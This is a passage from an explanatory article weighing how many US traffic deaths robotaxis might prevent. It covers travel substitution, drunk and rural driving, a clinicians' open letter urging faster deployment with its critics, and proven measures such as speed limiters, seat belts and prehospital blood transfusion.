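With E at 50%, the benefit disappears when k reaches 2. With E at 80%, k would have to reach 5, and with E at 20% only 1.25. LEVITATE's 8% increase in travel in Athens would reduce a benefit of 50% to 46%. Extra travel therefore seriously reduces the benefit only if the vehicles are not much safer than human drivers or cause much more driving.

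The number of deaths prevented also depends on how people travelled before. Someone who switches from driving to a robotaxi removes a human driver from the road, while someone who switches from a bus adds a car and removes no human driver unless the bus service shrinks. An analyst who counted both journeys simply as automated travel in the formula for expected deaths would credit them with the same benefit.

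### Whose driving the vehicles replace

The projection assumes that automated vehicles replace an average sample of human driving. Crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver cause 30% of US traffic deaths, so a robotaxi prevents far more harm when it takes home someone who would have driven drunk than when it carries a commuter who would have driven carefully.

Suppose drunk drivers do 1% of all driving, and automated vehicles replace 3% of all driving, including half of the drunk driving. (The 1% and the half are invented for this example.) The driving they replace would then account for about 17% of deaths instead of 3%, so they could prevent more than five times as many deaths over the same number of miles. If they mostly replaced sober taxi drivers, they would prevent fewer deaths than the projection suggests.

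The number of deaths prevented also depends on where automated vehicles replace human driving. NHTSA estimates that Arizona had 1.50 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, 2.6 times the rate in Massachusetts (0.57). About 41% of US traffic deaths occur on rural roads, where robotaxis have little track record.

### The doctors' case for faster deployment

In a guest essay for *The New York Times*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's results to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. CleanTechnica's *Car Crashes Are a Public Health Crisis Autonomous Cars Are the Cure* (2025) quotes his argument that there is a "public health imperative" to quickly expand the use of automated vehicles.

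Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol then organised an open letter with 18 other clinicians. Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths* cites a 92% reduction in crashes involving serious injury or death over more than 170 million Waymo miles. The signatories write that the effect could rival seat belts' if the results hold as more vehicles come into use. They ask states to replace unwarranted barriers with evidence-based rules, and governments to plan for people who drive for a living.

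The comparison with a medical trial has limits. Researchers in a trial usually assign patients to a treatment at random and decide beforehand when they may stop the trial, whereas Waymo chose where and when its vehicles would drive. The clear result is for injuries, not deaths. As the letter acknowledges, it also covers only one company's vehicles. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* notes that Waymo employees wrote the study behind the data and that some critics found Slotkin's essay too favourable to Waymo. Slotkin says that neither organiser is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in an automated-vehicle company.

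The signatories ask for better evidence as well as faster deployment. They want every operator to report its mileage alongside its crashes, and independent auditors to check the results against police reports, insurance claims and medical records. Later, in 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a possible source of such evidence. The voluntary programme would have evaluated automated vehicles and made more information about them public.

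The letter names New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C., as blocking automated vehicles or trying to. All five had traffic death rates below the national average in 2025, and together they accounted for 2,404 deaths, or 6.6% of the US total. At the projection's middle values, automated vehicles would prevent about 28 deaths a year in these places if they did 3% of the driving, and about 950 if they did all of it. The case against these barriers therefore depends less on the next few years than on whether they delay the growth of a much larger fleet, as in RAND's scenarios.

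### Speed control and other proven measures

The doctors' letter also supports public transport, safer roads, better speed enforcement and measures against drunk driving. These do not have to wait for new vehicles. Speeding-related crashes killed 11,288 people in the US in 2024. Preventing a tenth of those deaths (an illustrative fraction) would save about 1,130 lives a year, more than twice as many as automated vehicles would save in 2035 under the middle projection.

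Speed control can also be politically difficult. In 2016, two US agencies proposed requiring devices that limit the speed of heavy trucks. Truckers News' *RIP speed limiter mandate; DOT withdraws proposed rulemakings* reports their estimate that a 65 mph limit would save 63 to 214 lives a year. That range includes the 145 projected if automated vehicles do 1% of all driving. When the agencies asked for comments on a revised plan in 2022, they received 15,638, most of them opposed. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025), they withdrew the proposal in July 2025 for reasons that included cost and possible safety problems.

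Other measures can save lives during or after a crash. Among the car and light-truck occupants killed in 2024 whose seat-belt use was known, 48% were unbelted. NHTSA supports programmes that let ambulance crews give patients blood before they reach hospital, and cites research in which this reduced deaths among severely bleeding trauma patients by 37%.

US road deaths fell by 6,590 between 2021 and 2025, twice the number that automated vehicles would prevent in 2035 under the highest projection. Part of the fall was a recovery from the sharp rise during the pandemic, so its size is not a measure of what safety programmes achieved. Robotaxis can have contributed almost nothing, because they did so little of the driving. Naumann and colleagues argue for continued investment in a wide range of proven measures because most deaths would still occur with driver assistance. In the middle projection,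 automated vehicles would prevent just over 1% of deaths in 2035.
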